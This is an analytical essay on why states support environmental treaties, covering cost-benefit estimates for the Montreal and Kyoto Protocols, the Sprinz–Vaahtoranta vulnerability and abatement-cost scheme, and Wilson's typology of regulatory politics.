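Sunstein, building on Barrett, argues that neither the Montreal Protocol nor the Kyoto Protocol put the United States in a prisoner's dilemma, where a country loses by acting alone but gains if everybody acts. By the figures he cites, the United States would have gained a net $1,352 billion by making the Montreal cuts alone and $3,554 billion with the treaty. Meeting its Kyoto target would have cost it a net $325 billion alone and $313 billion if every party complied, so even guaranteed full compliance would not have made Kyoto worthwhile for the United States.

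A full test of free riding would also need a case in which the rest of the world cuts and the United States does not. The EPA did not publish that case, but it did estimate the effect of the United States going further than the treaty, to an 80% cut, while every other party kept to it. The extra health benefits minus the extra costs ranged from a loss of $11 billion to a gain of $11 billion. On these figures, the United States had an overwhelming reason to make the first cuts but almost none to go beyond the treaty on its own.

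### Where the benefits come from

Preventing skin cancer deaths accounts for 3,440 billion dollars of the 3,575 billion in benefits, or 96%. Without controls, the EPA expected ozone depletion to cause 3.7 million extra skin cancer deaths among Americans born before 2075. It expected the treaty to prevent all but about 90,000 of them, and valued each prevented death at 3 million dollars. Preventing non-fatal skin cancers adds 74 billion, and avoiding damage to crops, fish, plastics and harbours adds 58 billion. Preventing cataracts adds only 3 billion, although the EPA expected 20 million extra cases without controls.

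Many of these deaths lie far in the future. The EPA assumed that nobody lives past 90, so the last person born before 2075 dies by 2165. Sunstein attributes the benefits to preventing more than five million deaths by that year, but this larger number seems to include people born after 2075, whom the EPA left out of the 3,575 billion. A 1997 Canadian study that Sunstein also uses stopped at 2060 and counted 333,500 prevented skin cancer deaths worldwide, less than a tenth of the EPA's number for the United States alone. The shorter horizon greatly lowers the count, although other assumptions may differ too.

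The discount rate, which determines how much less a benefit counts the later it arrives, matters even more. At 2%, a benefit of 1,000 dollars a century from now counts as 138 dollars today, and at 6% it counts as 3 dollars. The EPA used 2%. It also assumed that the value of a prevented death would rise with incomes, by about 1.5% a year until 2075, which cancelled most of the discounting. DeCanio (2003), in *Economic Analysis, Environmental Policy, and Intergenerational Justice in the Reagan Administration*, reports that officials had adopted a principle of neutrality between generations, and that under this principle any reasonable comparison of costs and benefits overwhelmingly favoured regulation.

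The EPA also tried other assumptions, counting only prevented deaths as benefits.

| Discount rate and value of a prevented death | Benefit with the treaty (billions) | Benefit if the US acts alone (billions) | Cost to the US (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, 12 million dollars | 47,148 | 16,876 | 35 |
| 2%, 3 million dollars | 3,440 | 1,324 | 21 |
| 6%, 2 million dollars | 36 | 19 | 5 |

Even under the least favourable assumptions, which remove 99% of the benefit, acting alone returns almost four dollars for each dollar spent. The EPA's pessimistic estimate of costs at the 2% rate was 40 billion dollars, about twice its estimate of 21 billion. Doubling the 5 billion in the last row would still leave a return of nearly two to one. The size of the American gain is therefore very uncertain, but the country would still have gained if the EPA was right about what would happen without controls.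 The EPA assumed that CFC use would keep growing until 2050 and that at least half the ozone layer would be gone by 2100. Cheap substitutes might have displaced CFCs anyway, and people might have stayed out of the sun, either of which would have made the gain from controls smaller.

### Acting alone would have bought time

American cuts alone would have slowed ozone loss but not stopped it. The EPA projected the losses for 2075, and Sunstein gives those for 2050 and 2100.

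| Year | Ozone loss with no controls | If the US acts alone | With the treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2050 | 15.7% | 10.4% | 1.9% |
| 2075 | 50% | 27.4% | 1.9% |
| 2100 | 50% | 49% | 1.2% |

The EPA capped the estimated loss at 50% because its model could not handle larger losses. As other countries used more CFCs, American restraint would have mattered less, and by 2100 it would have made almost no difference. For Americans born after 2075, the EPA estimated the benefit at $680 billion with the treaty and $53 billion without it.

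The United States could therefore profit from cutting its own use, but those cuts alone could not protect the ozone layer. To pass Olson's test in full, it would have to gain even after paying for every country's cuts. The Canadian study estimated the worldwide cost at 235 billion dollars. If the EPA's 3,575 billion is right, the United States could have paid that cost and still gained far more than it spent. But the Canadian study estimated the benefit to the whole world, up to 2060, at only about 1,130 billion. On that estimate, *C*/*V* is about 0.21, so the United States passes only if it receives more than about 21 percent of the world's benefit. Sunstein does not report the American share.

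The United States acted alone on the cheapest part of the problem. In 1978 it banned CFCs in non-essential spray cans, and aerosol production fell by nearly 95%. Little happened in the early 1980s, and in 1982 members of the American delegation to the international talks indicated that they would not have supported the ban had they known in 1977 what they had since learned. In 1983 the government began to press for international controls, asking other countries to copy its spray-can ban, which would have cost Americans almost nothing. By 1987 it wanted a treaty that would cut CFCs by 95%. Nobody can know whether it would have made deep cuts without one.

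The United States still had good reason to want the treaty. By the EPA's figures, other countries' participation was worth another $2,202 billion to Americans. The first fund to help poor countries comply was tiny by comparison, at about $400 million.

### Kyoto and later estimates

The Kyoto figures measure the value of a weak treaty, which is much less than that of a stable climate. Nordhaus and Boyer put the worldwide cost of climate change at about 4 trillion dollars, but expected Kyoto to reduce warming by only 0.03°C by 2100. The treaty set no limits for developing countries, required modest cuts from the rest and could not undo past emissions. Sunstein himself assumed that the United States would gain nothing by acting alone. American cuts would have had some effect, though probably worth less than the 12 billion dollars Americans would gain from the whole treaty.

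The 325 billion dollar cost assumes that industrialised countries can trade emission permits with one another. Nordhaus and Boyer's estimates range from 91 billion dollars with worldwide trading to 852 billion with no effective trading. For the United States to break even on Kyoto, the benefit would have had to be 27 times as large at the 325 billion dollar cost and about 8 times as large at the 91 billion dollar cost.

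Several later estimates of climate damage are much higher. The Stern Review, which the British Treasury published in 2006, put the loss at 5% to 20% of world output. The older figures put American damage at 0.45% of national output for 2.5°C of warming. In *Comment on Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2008), Orszag and Dinan, then both at the Congressional Budget Office, criticise these figures for treating a small chance of disaster as a modest but certain loss. A 2% chance of losing a quarter of all income, for example, would count as a certain loss of 0.5%. They suggest treating emission cuts as insurance, which people buy even when the premium exceeds their average loss.

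The economists Adrien Bilal and Diego Känzig went further in 2024. They estimated that one degree of warming lowers world output by 12%, far more than most other estimates, and concluded that a country as large as the United States would gain from cutting its emissions alone. Cutting emissions has also become cheaper, since the cost of solar power and of lithium-ion batteries fell by more than 80% during the 2010s. If the highest damage estimates are right, a large country now gains by acting alone on climate, as it did on ozone. But the American gain on ozone held even under the EPA's harshest assumptions, while the gain on climate depends on which damage estimate one accepts. Later estimates also cannot explain why the United States rejected Kyoto, because officials did not have them at the time.

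### Did countries cut before they had to?

If other countries also stood to gain by acting alone, they should have cut their emissions without waiting for the treaty to bind them. *The voluntary provision of a pure public good* (Murdoch and Sandler, 1997) tested this on CFC emissions in the late 1980s. In its model, each country makes the cut that is best for itself given what the others do, which economists call Nash behaviour. The model predicts that cuts rise almost linearly with national income, after allowing for differences in how much countries value the ozone layer, and the data fitted this prediction. An earlier version, *The Public Economics of the Montreal Protocol on the Ozone Layer* (Sandler and Murdoch, 1994), suggested that the treaty may have been "more symbolic than a true instance of cooperation".

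The finding depends on the data. Wagner (2009), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good?*, points out that most of the emission figures were imputed, or estimated to fill gaps. They showed larger cuts than the countries had reported to the UN Environment Programme (UNEP). Imputation can also create a false pattern. For example, if a statistician fills the gaps by dividing a regional total in proportion to national income, larger economies will appear to make larger cuts whatever they really did. Wagner concludes that something like this probably happened. When he repeated the analysis with the UNEP data, he rejected the straight-line relationship.

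Murdoch and Sandler (2009), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good and the Montreal Protocol*, replied that policymakers could respond only to the information available at the time, which was the data set they had used. This defence is weak because, although the data may show what governments believed about one another, the study set out to explain the cuts that countries actually made. Murdoch and Sandler also replied, more convincingly, that large producers probably stockpiled CFCs before switching their factories to substitutes, and that these stocks could distort the UNEP figures.

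Even with perfect data, the test would not separate self-interest from cooperation very well. Larger economies generally used more CFCs, so a treaty that required the same percentage cut from every country would also produce larger cuts in tonnes from larger economies. Governments were negotiating throughout the late 1980s, and as Sunstein notes, some may have cut early because they expected binding limits. Swanson and Mason (2002), in *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements*, compared expected emissions with and without cooperation and concluded that the treaty had a real effect. Longden (2014) found that successful cuts were associated with a concerted policy effort, but found no consistent tendency for emissions to fall as countries became rich.

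Beron, Murdoch and Vijverberg (2003), in *Why cooperate?*, studied countries' decisions to ratify the Montreal Protocol using a correlated probit, a statistical model of yes-or-no choices in which each country's choice can depend on the others'. They rejected free riding as a motive for staying out and found little evidence that countries followed their largest trading partners. Most countries seem to have decided without regard to what others did.

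The statistical studies are evidence about joining the treaty on its actual terms, which let developing countries increase their CFC use for ten years, offered them money and restricted trade with countries that stayed out. A country that joined on those terms might have been a free rider without them, so the studies do not show how many countries would have acted alone. The EPA's calculation remains the best evidence about the United States.

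### Whether a nation calculates

A national gain explains American policy only if officials acted on it, and there is good evidence that they did on ozone. The EPA's final figures came too late to influence the treaty, which the Senate had approved more than four months earlier. But *Stratospheric Ozone*, a May 1987 paper for the Reagan administration's cabinet-level Domestic Policy Council, set the goal of a policy "in which the benefits outweigh the costs" and warned that inaction could be enormously costly. The EPA and the sceptical White House budget office were still arguing at the time. Sunstein quotes a senior participant who credited a study by the president's Council of Economic Advisers with a major break in the dispute.

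The evidence on Kyoto is much weaker. Daniel Magraw, a government official for most of 1992 to 2001, denies in *The Worst of Times, or "It Wouldn't Be Cool"* (2008) that any commonly accepted cost-benefit analysis played a strong role. Magraw describes a position that emerged from bargaining among departments with different duties, under a Congress hostile to regulation and then a president with close ties to the oil industry. When a member of Magraw's staff asked George W. Bush in 2001 why he would not sign Kyoto, Bush reportedly answered that it "wouldn't be cool". Magraw's strongest example is the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which the Senate had not approved even though Presidents Clinton and Bush, the security establishment, industry and environmental groups all supported it.

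Sunstein argues that senators had an intuitive sense that Kyoto would cost much and achieve little, not that they had read Nordhaus and Boyer. This is plausible, but such an intuition is hard to distinguish from the effect of lobbying, since the industries that opposed Kyoto spent years telling senators the same thing.

A more basic objection comes from public choice theory, which applies economic reasoning to politics. *Sunstein and the Political Economy of Climate Policy*, a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, argues that groups with concentrated costs or benefits often decide policy, regardless of the total costs and benefits to the country. For example, the industries that lost most from a carbon tax would probably block it, even if the government offset the tax by cutting others and growth did not suffer.

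The EPA's estimate of the national cost, 21 billion dollars, does not show who would gain and who would lose. It leaves out the higher prices that users of scarce CFCs would pay, because that money would go to other Americans. These payments would total between 1.9 and 7.3 billion dollars by 2000, and under the quota system that the EPA thought most straightforward, they would go to the CFC producers. Most of the benefits of protecting the ozone layer would go to people not yet born, who could not vote or lobby.

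Sunstein's account is most convincing as an explanation of what was politically possible for American leaders. The benefits of protecting the ozone layer so far exceeded the costs that a president sceptical of regulation could support it, and the much larger gain from a treaty than from acting alone explains why the United States pressed other countries to join. But a national gain is not enough to make a country act. If Bilal and Känzig are right, the United States would now gain from cutting its carbon emissions even if no other country did, yet it left the Paris Agreement in January 2026.

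## Ecological vulnerability and abatement cost as causes of state positions

Few countries have an estimate as detailed as the EPA's, so a theory that covers many states has to rely on less detailed data. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta (1994), in *The interest-based explanation of international environmental policy*, predict a state's position from its ecological vulnerability (the damage it expects from the pollution) and its abatement cost (what it must spend or forgo to cut its own emissions). Rating each as high or low gives four kinds of state.

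| | Low vulnerability | High vulnerability |
|---|---|---|
| **Low abatement cost** | Bystander | Pusher |
| **High abatement cost** | Dragger | Intermediate |

A pusher is a state that expects serious damage from pollution and can cut its own cheaply, so it demands strict international rules. A dragger expects little damage and faces high abatement costs, so it resists them. An intermediate expects serious damage but also faces high costs, while a bystander has low costs and expects little damage. Intermediates and bystanders should both favour weaker rules than a pusher and stricter ones than a dragger, but the theory does not predict which of the two will favour stricter rules.

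A state can move from one cell to another. Cheaper technology or money from richer countries can turn a dragger into a bystander or an intermediate into a pusher. New evidence of damage can turn a bystander into a pusher.

In *National Self-interest*, Sprinz and Vaahtoranta (2002) extended the scheme to what states do after the negotiations. They expect a pusher that signs a treaty to meet or exceed its requirements. A pusher that refuses to sign because the treaty is too weak would still carry out much of it. A dragger may sign to obtain money or influence the next treaty, and then do very little. If so, a signature is weak evidence that a state wants the rules.

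### The tests on ozone and sulphur

The 1994 article applied the scheme to the Montreal Protocol and to the 1985 Helsinki Protocol, in which European states agreed to cut emissions of sulphur, a cause of acid rain, by 30% from their 1980 level by 1993. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta measured vulnerability to ozone loss by the rate of skin cancer. For acid rain, they measured how far actual pollution exceeded critical loads, the amounts of acid that soils, forests and lakes can absorb without lasting harm. They expressed abatement costs as a share of national income, so the same cost counts as a heavier burden for a poorer country.

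The skin cancer rate is a rough measure of vulnerability because it depends heavily on skin colour and exposure to the sun. It shows how susceptible a population already is, but not how much extra ultraviolet radiation that population will receive. The critical loads data date from 1991, six years after the Helsinki Protocol.

In 2002, Sprinz and Vaahtoranta judged that their predictions for ozone had been "largely borne out". For sulphur, the scheme explained only the pushers well, and most states in the other three groups were passive.

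The table below uses figures for 24 European countries from Sprinz (1992), *The Impact of International and Domestic Factors*, to show where the scheme works on sulphur. It divides the countries at the median of each variable and counts those that had ratified the protocol by 1991.

| Predicted type | Countries | Ratified |
|---|---|---|
| Pusher | Austria, Belgium, Denmark, France, Netherlands, Switzerland, West Germany | 7 of 7 |
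| Bystander | Britain, Finland, Italy, Norway, Sweden | 4 of 5 |
| Intermediate | Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia, East Germany, Ireland, Poland | 2 of 5 |
| Dragger | Greece, Hungary, Portugal, Romania, Soviet Union, Spain, Yugoslavia | 2 of 7 |

If the scheme is taken to predict that pushers ratify and draggers do not, it is right about 12 of 14 countries, all but Hungary and the Soviet Union. Abatement cost separates ratifiers from non-ratifiers better than vulnerability does. Eleven of the 12 countries with low costs ratified, compared with four of the 12 with high costs. By vulnerability, nine of the 12 more vulnerable countries ratified, compared with six of the 12 less vulnerable ones.

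Sprinz's own comparison supports the same conclusion. Countries that ratified expected to spend an average of 0.20% of GDP a year on the cuts, while the others would have had to spend 1.05%. Without Romania and Yugoslavia, the average for non-ratifiers falls to 0.38%. Countries that ratified were also more vulnerable on average, but the difference was not statistically significant.

It is odd to class Norway and Sweden as bystanders, since acidified lakes were a particular worry in the Nordic countries and Sweden raised acid rain at a UN conference in 1972. A measure that combines soils, forests and lakes may understate what the two countries had at stake. In his dissertation, *Why Countries Support International Environmental Agreements* (1992), Sprinz therefore tried three measures of damage, each in a regression that also included cost.

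When vulnerability was measured by critical loads, an extra abatement cost of 0.1% of GDP halved the odds that a country supported the sulphur protocol. One step up the vulnerability scale roughly doubled the odds, although this estimate was less certain. With damage to lakes and rivers as the measure, one step up the scale multiplied the odds by about four, and cost had no significant effect. With damage to forests, only cost mattered. Sprinz also analysed a 1988 declaration in which a smaller group of countries promised to cut nitrogen oxides by 30%. No measure of damage had a clear effect in that analysis, and cost was significant in two of three regressions.

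These results are fragile. Bulgaria ratified the sulphur protocol despite an expected cost of 1.81% of GDP. Sprinz left Bulgaria out of the regressions on critical loads and forests because it influenced the estimates so much, but kept it in the regression on lakes. This may partly explain why cost seemed not to matter in the lakes regression.

Britain was the only country with low costs that refused to ratify. Its expected cost was 0.04% of GDP, the same as Austria's and Denmark's. But only 15% of the sulphur that fell on Britain came from abroad, the lowest share of the 24 countries, and Britain was the fourth-largest emitter. Neither vulnerability nor cost measures where a country's pollution comes from or where it goes. A country needs a treaty to protect itself if most of its pollution comes from its neighbours, but gains little from one if its own pollution blows away. On average, the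 countries that ratified received 69% of their sulphur from abroad and the others 47%, a significant difference. Britain's refusal was still not inevitable. According to a note in the 1994 article, the Department of the Environment was willing to sign, but Margaret Thatcher, then prime minister, overruled it.

Access to technology also mattered, at least for nitrogen. Sprinz interviewed 120 specialists in eight countries. In the countries that had signed the nitrogen declaration, all the specialists who answered said their country made equipment for controlling acid rain, compared with an average of 44% in the other countries. For the sulphur protocol, the gap was much smaller and not significant. Firms that sell such equipment have a concentrated stake in a strict rule. In the dissertation, countries where these firms had more political influence relative to the polluters were more likely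 to support the sulphur protocol, although that result is based on only eight countries.

### West Germany and the United States on ozone

The scheme classified West Germany as a dragger on ozone and the United States as an intermediate, but both supported large cuts by the end of the negotiations.

Falling costs can explain much of the German shift, and they made a rating based on earlier costs out of date. By May 1987 the country was moving towards eliminating CFCs by 2000. It later brought the date forward to 1995, after the government concluded that alternatives were close to commercial use for nearly all purposes.

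The American case shows a deeper problem with the scheme, which compares a country's costs with those of other countries rather than with its own benefits. American costs were high by that measure, but the EPA expected the benefits to be far larger. An intermediate in that position has good reason to act like a pusher.

For the same reason, the scheme cannot explain why the ozone treaty succeeded and the climate treaties did not. Dividing countries at the average produces pushers and draggers on any problem, even one where every country would gain from strict rules. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta recognised this and suggested rating countries against a common threshold across many kinds of pollution, which would allow the scheme to predict more pushers on one problem than on another. But this requires a common unit for harms as different as skin cancer and dead forests. Money is the obvious candidate,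 and using it would require the kind of calculation the EPA made.

### How the United States and Britain changed places

The United States pressed for controls on ozone-depleting chemicals but resisted them on greenhouse gases. Britain was reluctant to control ozone-depleting chemicals but has supported limits on greenhouse gases. These differences count against explanations that rely on a lasting national trait, such as wealth or a general attitude to treaties, because such a trait should have produced the same position on both issues.

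On climate, the damage estimates available in 2007 fit the theory well. Orszag and Dinan reproduce Sunstein's estimates that 2.5°C of warming would cost the richer European countries 2.83% of output, about six times the American loss of 0.45%. China would lose 0.22% and India 4.93%, while Russia would gain 0.65%. Russia nevertheless ratified Kyoto. Its emissions had collapsed along with Soviet industry, so its target required no cuts. Because it faced neither expected damage nor abatement costs, the theory classes it as a bystander.

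The British half of the reversal is weaker evidence. The 2.83% figure is an average for Europe, and Britain's own loss may have been quite different. Britain also turned down the sulphur protocol in 1985, while it was resisting controls on CFCs. Its support for climate treaties came later, so British governments may have changed their attitude to environmental treaties in general.

In a study that Sprinz and Vaahtoranta discuss, Yasuko Kawashima interviewed experts in five industrialised countries about their governments' policies on carbon dioxide. Those from Britain, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands were concerned about the damage from climate change, while the Americans stressed the cost of preventing it. This supports the theory, but pressure from within the European Union had also influenced Britain. In Germany, Japan and the Netherlands, political leaders had pushed for cuts regardless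 of the evidence on damage or cost.

Leaders matter in the United States too. Since 2016 the country has joined the Paris Agreement twice and left it twice, and each reversal followed a change of president. Its ecological vulnerability and abatement cost did not change in step with these reversals.

### Tests on climate positions

Two studies have applied the scheme to many countries' climate policies, and its predictions were only slightly better than chance in both. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta report that Ian Rowlands rated 24 countries in 1995. He judged vulnerability by the expected effects of warming on sea level and agriculture, and abatement cost by energy needs and the scope for switching fuels. He predicted whether each country would promote an agreement, resist one or remain passive, and was right about 11. Guessing at random among the three positions would get about eight right.

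In an undergraduate thesis, *Explaining the Negotiating Positions of Countries Within the Paris Agreement*, Schuster (2018) compared the scheme's predictions with the pledges of 116 countries. Schuster measured vulnerability with an index from the University of Notre Dame and used carbon dioxide emissions per dollar of output as a proxy for abatement cost. The thesis sorted the pledges into four equal groups, from draggers to pushers, by how far each exceeded or fell short of the country's fair share of the global effort.

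The scheme put 37 countries (32%) in the right group, compared with 29 expected from random sorting. It put 79 (68%) in the right group or one next to it, compared with about 73 by chance. Schuster concludes from the larger count, which includes 42 near misses, that the theory does rather well. The worst misses include China, South Africa, Thailand, Kazakhstan and Mauritius, which the scheme classified as draggers although their pledges made them pushers.

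In Schuster's data, more vulnerable countries tended to make stronger pledges, while abatement cost made little difference, which is roughly the opposite of what Sprinz found for acid rain. Of the 44 more vulnerable countries, 30 made pledges in the stronger half, compared with 28 of the other 72. The share was about half among both low-cost and high-cost countries.

The choice of measures may have produced this result. Schuster's fair shares take account of emissions since 1850, so most poor countries have small shares that are easy to meet. The vulnerability index rates countries as more vulnerable if they are less able to adapt, as most poor countries are. Emissions per dollar are also a doubtful guide to cost, since a wasteful economy may have many cheap ways to cut. Schuster cites two earlier studies, by Tubi and colleagues and by Bättig and Bernauer, in which vulnerability poorly predicted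 a country's commitment to cutting emissions.

### What counts as a state's interest

A theory of interests becomes circular if the only evidence of a state's interest is the position it took. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta mostly avoid this by measuring vulnerability and cost separately, but the problem returns when they appeal to perceptions. For example, they argue that West Germany changed its policy on acid rain in the early 1980s after Germans learned how badly their forests were damaged. This is believable, but one could explain away any failed prediction by supposing that the government saw its interests differently. Perceptions therefore need separate evidence, preferably from before the decision. Sprinz conducted his interviews in 1990 and 1991, when the specialists already knew which treaties their countries had signed.

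Abatement cost raises a similar difficulty, because it can be both a cause and a result of policy. The prospect of a strict rule gives firms a reason to develop substitutes, which then make the rule cheaper to meet. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta found that falling costs made countries more willing to accept strict rules on ozone, but some of those costs may have fallen because firms expected the rules. Sprinz approximated what officials could have known about acid rain costs by using engineering estimates published close to the time of each agreement. The sulphur estimates left out energy saving, so they probably overstate the cost for countries that could have used less fuel.

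A single rating for a whole country can also hide large differences within it. *Political Cleavages and Changing Exposure to Global Warming* (Gazmararian and Milner 2022) uses an economic model that estimates the effects of warming on small areas and allows people to move and trade in response. In this model Brazil, India, Nigeria and Spain lose, while Canada, Norway and Russia may gain. The United States and China are close to the dividing line, because some of their regions lose heavily and others may benefit. A moderate national average can therefore mean either that nobody has much at stake or that regions have large and opposing stakes.

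People in the worst-hit regions may also have less influence than their losses would suggest. Gazmararian and Milner point out that damage leaves these residents with less money to spend on politics, and that some will move to a safer part of the country instead of campaigning for lower emissions.

Their main test uses the number of climate laws in force in each country since 1990. After more climate-related disasters, countries that the model projects will lose from warming were more likely to add laws than countries that may gain. Cities showed a similar pattern after extreme temperatures. Vulnerability therefore seems to affect policy mainly after people have experienced some of the damage, which could explain why studies that compare countries at a single moment find so little effect. A count of laws is a crude measure of effort, but the pattern also held when only the most stringent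 laws were counted.

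## Wilson's four types of regulatory politics

A government's position on a treaty depends partly on domestic politics, which James Q. Wilson's typology classifies. Wilson developed it in the 1970s, partly in response to economists who believed that regulation mostly serves the industries it covers.

### Regulation as a favour to industry

Stigler (1971) argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that an industry usually obtains its own regulation and benefits most from it. This view became known as capture theory. A government can give an industry money, keep out new competitors, hold back substitute products or fix prices. Stigler expected every industry with enough political power to seek barriers to entry, because new firms would otherwise enter and share any cash subsidy. When he wrote, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines, had not admitted a new major carrier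 since its creation in 1938.

Stigler also studied the weight limits that American states put on trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were starting to take freight from the railways. The limits were looser in states where farmers had more trucks, where roads were better, and where rail journeys were longer, so that trucks competed less with railways. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the railway. That rule is hard to explain without railway lobbying. The result for roads is weaker evidence of lobbying, since a government that cared only about the public would also keep heavy trucks off poor roads.

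Peltzman (1976), in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation*, turned Stigler's argument into a model of a regulator who wants votes. The regulator's majority is

*M* = *n* × *f* − (*N* − *n*) × *h*

where *N* is the number of voters, *n* the number who benefit, *f* the probability that a beneficiary supports the regulator and *h* the probability that anyone else opposes the regulator. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 voters gain from a high regulated price. If 90% of them support the regulator and 0.5% of the others object, the regulator gains 900 votes and loses 495. If a still higher price raised the objectors to 1.2%, the regulator would lose 1,188 votes, more than all the beneficiaries could supply.

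Producers can spend money to reduce *h*, but the regulator still sets the price below the most profitable level, because near that level a further increase adds almost nothing to profits and still angers customers. The regulator may also favour some customers over others. Peltzman concluded that regulators do not serve one economic interest exclusively, even though small groups with large stakes have an advantage.

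Wilson thought capture theory was much too simple. He pointed out that if airlines try to capture their regulator, professors will presumably try to capture the National Science Foundation (quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day*, 2013). In the late 1970s, he sent students into government agencies to test the theory, according to Contemporary Thinkers' *The Politics of Regulation*.

Later experience supports some of Wilson's doubts. Sunstein, who oversaw the review of federal regulations from 2009 to 2012, calls Stigler's general rule false in an essay in *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (Lancieri, Zingales and colleagues, 2022). One of his examples is a 2014 rule that requires rear-view cameras in new cars. Carmakers strenuously opposed it, and officials expected it to cost more than $600 million a year. Sunstein chose his examples, so they do not show how common such rules are. But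 Peltzman, who admires Stigler's theory, concedes in the same collection that industries often, and perhaps mainly, resist new regulation.

### The environmental laws of 1969 to 1973

Between 1969 and 1973 the United States adopted the National Environmental Policy Act, the Endangered Species Act and major amendments to its air and water pollution laws. The amendments imposed heavy costs on industry, while nearly everyone shared the benefits. The legal scholar Daniel Farber argued that, by Olson's logic, environmental groups should not have organised effectively and the laws should not have passed.

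Schroeder, in *Rational Choice Versus Republican Moment* (1998), replied that a large group has votes even if it has little money. In a model by Arthur Denzau and Michael Munger, interest groups with money but no votes cannot sway a legislator whose constituents understand how a policy affects them. The environmental vote was also growing. Membership in seven national conservation groups rose from 124,000 in 1960 to 819,000 in 1969. Schroeder estimates that people willing to vote on the issue made up 5% to 7% of the electorate, assuming there were four times as many of them as there were members of such groups in 1972. President Nixon and Senator Edmund Muskie, a likely challenger, competed to be the leading champion of environmental laws.

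It is less clear why self-interested people would go to the polls for the environment. Schroeder uses a standard formula for the reward from voting:

*R* = *pb* − *c* + *d*

Here *b* is the voter's benefit if the preferred candidate wins, *p* the chance that one vote decides the result, *c* the cost of voting and *d* the satisfaction of voting itself. Rising incomes and worries about health increased *b* in the 1960s, but *p* is tiny in a national election. Schroeder suggests that people may still take part if they believe success requires nearly everybody. Hornstein, in *Self-Interest, Politics, and the Environment*, objects that nobody in a bloc of 4 or 5 million voters would feel indispensable. This objection doesn't affect Schroeder's simpler argument that about 70 million people were going to vote anyway, and those who cared about pollution needed only to prefer the greener candidate.

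Schroeder admits that this does not explain why industry failed to stop the laws. Wilson's typology offers an explanation.

### Who organises in each type

Wilson set out the scheme in the last chapter of *Political Organizations* (1973) and developed it in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), a book on nine regulatory programmes. Capture is likely in only one of the scheme's four types.

| | Diffuse costs | Concentrated costs |
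|---|---|---|
| **Concentrated benefits** | Client politics (airline regulation, 1938) | Interest-group politics (workplace safety) |
| **Diffuse benefits** | Majoritarian politics (Social Security, 1935) | Entrepreneurial politics (car safety, 1966) |

In client politics, the beneficiaries organise and the people who pay do not. According to Gustavsson (1980), in *Types of Policy and Types of Politics*, Wilson expected the industry to try to limit competition. He also expected both the industry and its agency to avoid publicity, because it might provoke the people who pay to organise. The Civil Aeronautics Board fits this pattern well. According to the textbook chapter *Assessing the Lay of the Land*, it kept out new airlines and opposed lower fares for about four decades.

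In interest-group politics, both sides are organised. Trade unions, for example, want safer workplaces, and employers do not want to pay for them. Wilson expected such a law to resemble a contract that defines each side's rights and duties. Both sides then try to renegotiate it, often in the courts, and neither wins permanently.

In majoritarian politics, neither side has much reason to organise. When Congress created Social Security, the national pension scheme, the costs and expected benefits were each spread across a large part of the population. The outcome of such a proposal depends mainly on public opinion and on beliefs about what government should do. Many such proposals are not acted on. Protection against asteroids would benefit everyone at a small cost to each taxpayer, but no strong lobby supports or opposes it.

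Entrepreneurial politics is the reverse of client politics. The firms that would bear the costs organise and the public that would benefit does not, so the firms should normally win. Wilson noted, however, that Congress passed the car safety laws of the 1960s over the objections of well-organised business groups. He credited such victories to policy entrepreneurs, who mobilise the public or speak on its behalf.

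### How a policy entrepreneur wins

A policy entrepreneur needs only to convince legislators that voters are paying attention, not to enrol millions of motorists in an organisation. In 1965 Ralph Nader, a young lawyer, published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, which accused carmakers of neglecting safety. General Motors hired private detectives to investigate Nader, and in March 1966 its president had to apologise before a Senate subcommittee. Congress passed a federal car safety law later that year. Nader had a scandal, journalists eager to report it, senators who could gain from holding hearings and a cause that few people would oppose in public.

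Wilson expected campaigners to present the problem as an evil and, if possible, to personify it in a company or a victim. They then have little reason to compromise, because doing so would weaken the bill's moral appeal. The resulting law can be stricter than anything the two sides would have negotiated. Donald Elliott and colleagues, whom Schroeder cites, make a related argument about the laws of 1969 to 1973. They argue that environmental groups could not approve a milder bill because the groups were still too new to have much standing in the bargaining.

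*In the Metaverse, Politicians Can Hear You Scream* (Culpepper, Lee and Shandler, 2026) reports a survey experiment on how scandals affect voters in France, Germany, Britain and the United States. Some participants read news coverage of the 2018 Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy misused Facebook users' data. In all four countries, the coverage made readers angrier, increased their support for regulating technology companies and made the issue more important to them. People who considered it more important were also more willing to take political action.

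The change in how important voters consider the issue may matter as much as the change in their opinion. Culpepper and colleagues point out that politicians may see little reason to antagonise a powerful industry over an issue voters consider minor, even if most voters want the rule. But the experiment measured attitudes, which do not always lead to laws. The Niskanen Center's introduction to an interview with Culpepper and Lee, *Can Corporate Scandals Reinvigorate Democracy*, describes the record of policy change after scandals as mixed, especially in the United States.

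### What happens after the law passes

Public attention usually fades, while the regulated firms have as much at stake as before. Kellow (2015), in *From Policy Typologies to Policy Feedback*, draws on the political scientist Murray Edelman, who argued that merely passing a law can reassure the public. The law's supporters then lose interest, while the firms keep lobbying the agency that carries it out. A vague law helps the firms because it leaves more for the agency to decide. Before a law passes, opponents can also exploit fading attention by calling for more study until the crisis is over.

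Such laws do not always weaken, however. Wilson was struck by how much agencies fear scandal. DeLong (1982), in *Models of Regulation*, a review of Wilson's book, gives the example of American drug regulators, who fear approving another thalidomide, the sedative that caused severe birth defects, more than delaying a drug that might save lives. This fear can keep an agency strict long after the original campaign has ended.

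Permanent organisations may also come to represent the public. The Environmental Defense Fund and the Natural Resources Defense Council, founded in 1967 and 1970, relied on lawsuits and foundation grants in their early years, so they could keep up pressure without a mass membership. *Assessing the Lay of the Land* now classes environmental protection as interest-group politics because both sides are often well organised.

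### Bootleggers and Baptists

An entrepreneur's task is easier if some firms would profit from the rule. The economist Bruce Yandle called this pattern "bootleggers and Baptists", after laws in the American South that banned the sale of liquor on Sundays. Baptists campaigned for the ban on moral grounds, which gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for it. Bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, quietly supported it because it closed their legal competitors for the day. The two groups did not need to meet. Yandle argued that social regulation lasts when both kinds of supporter want it.

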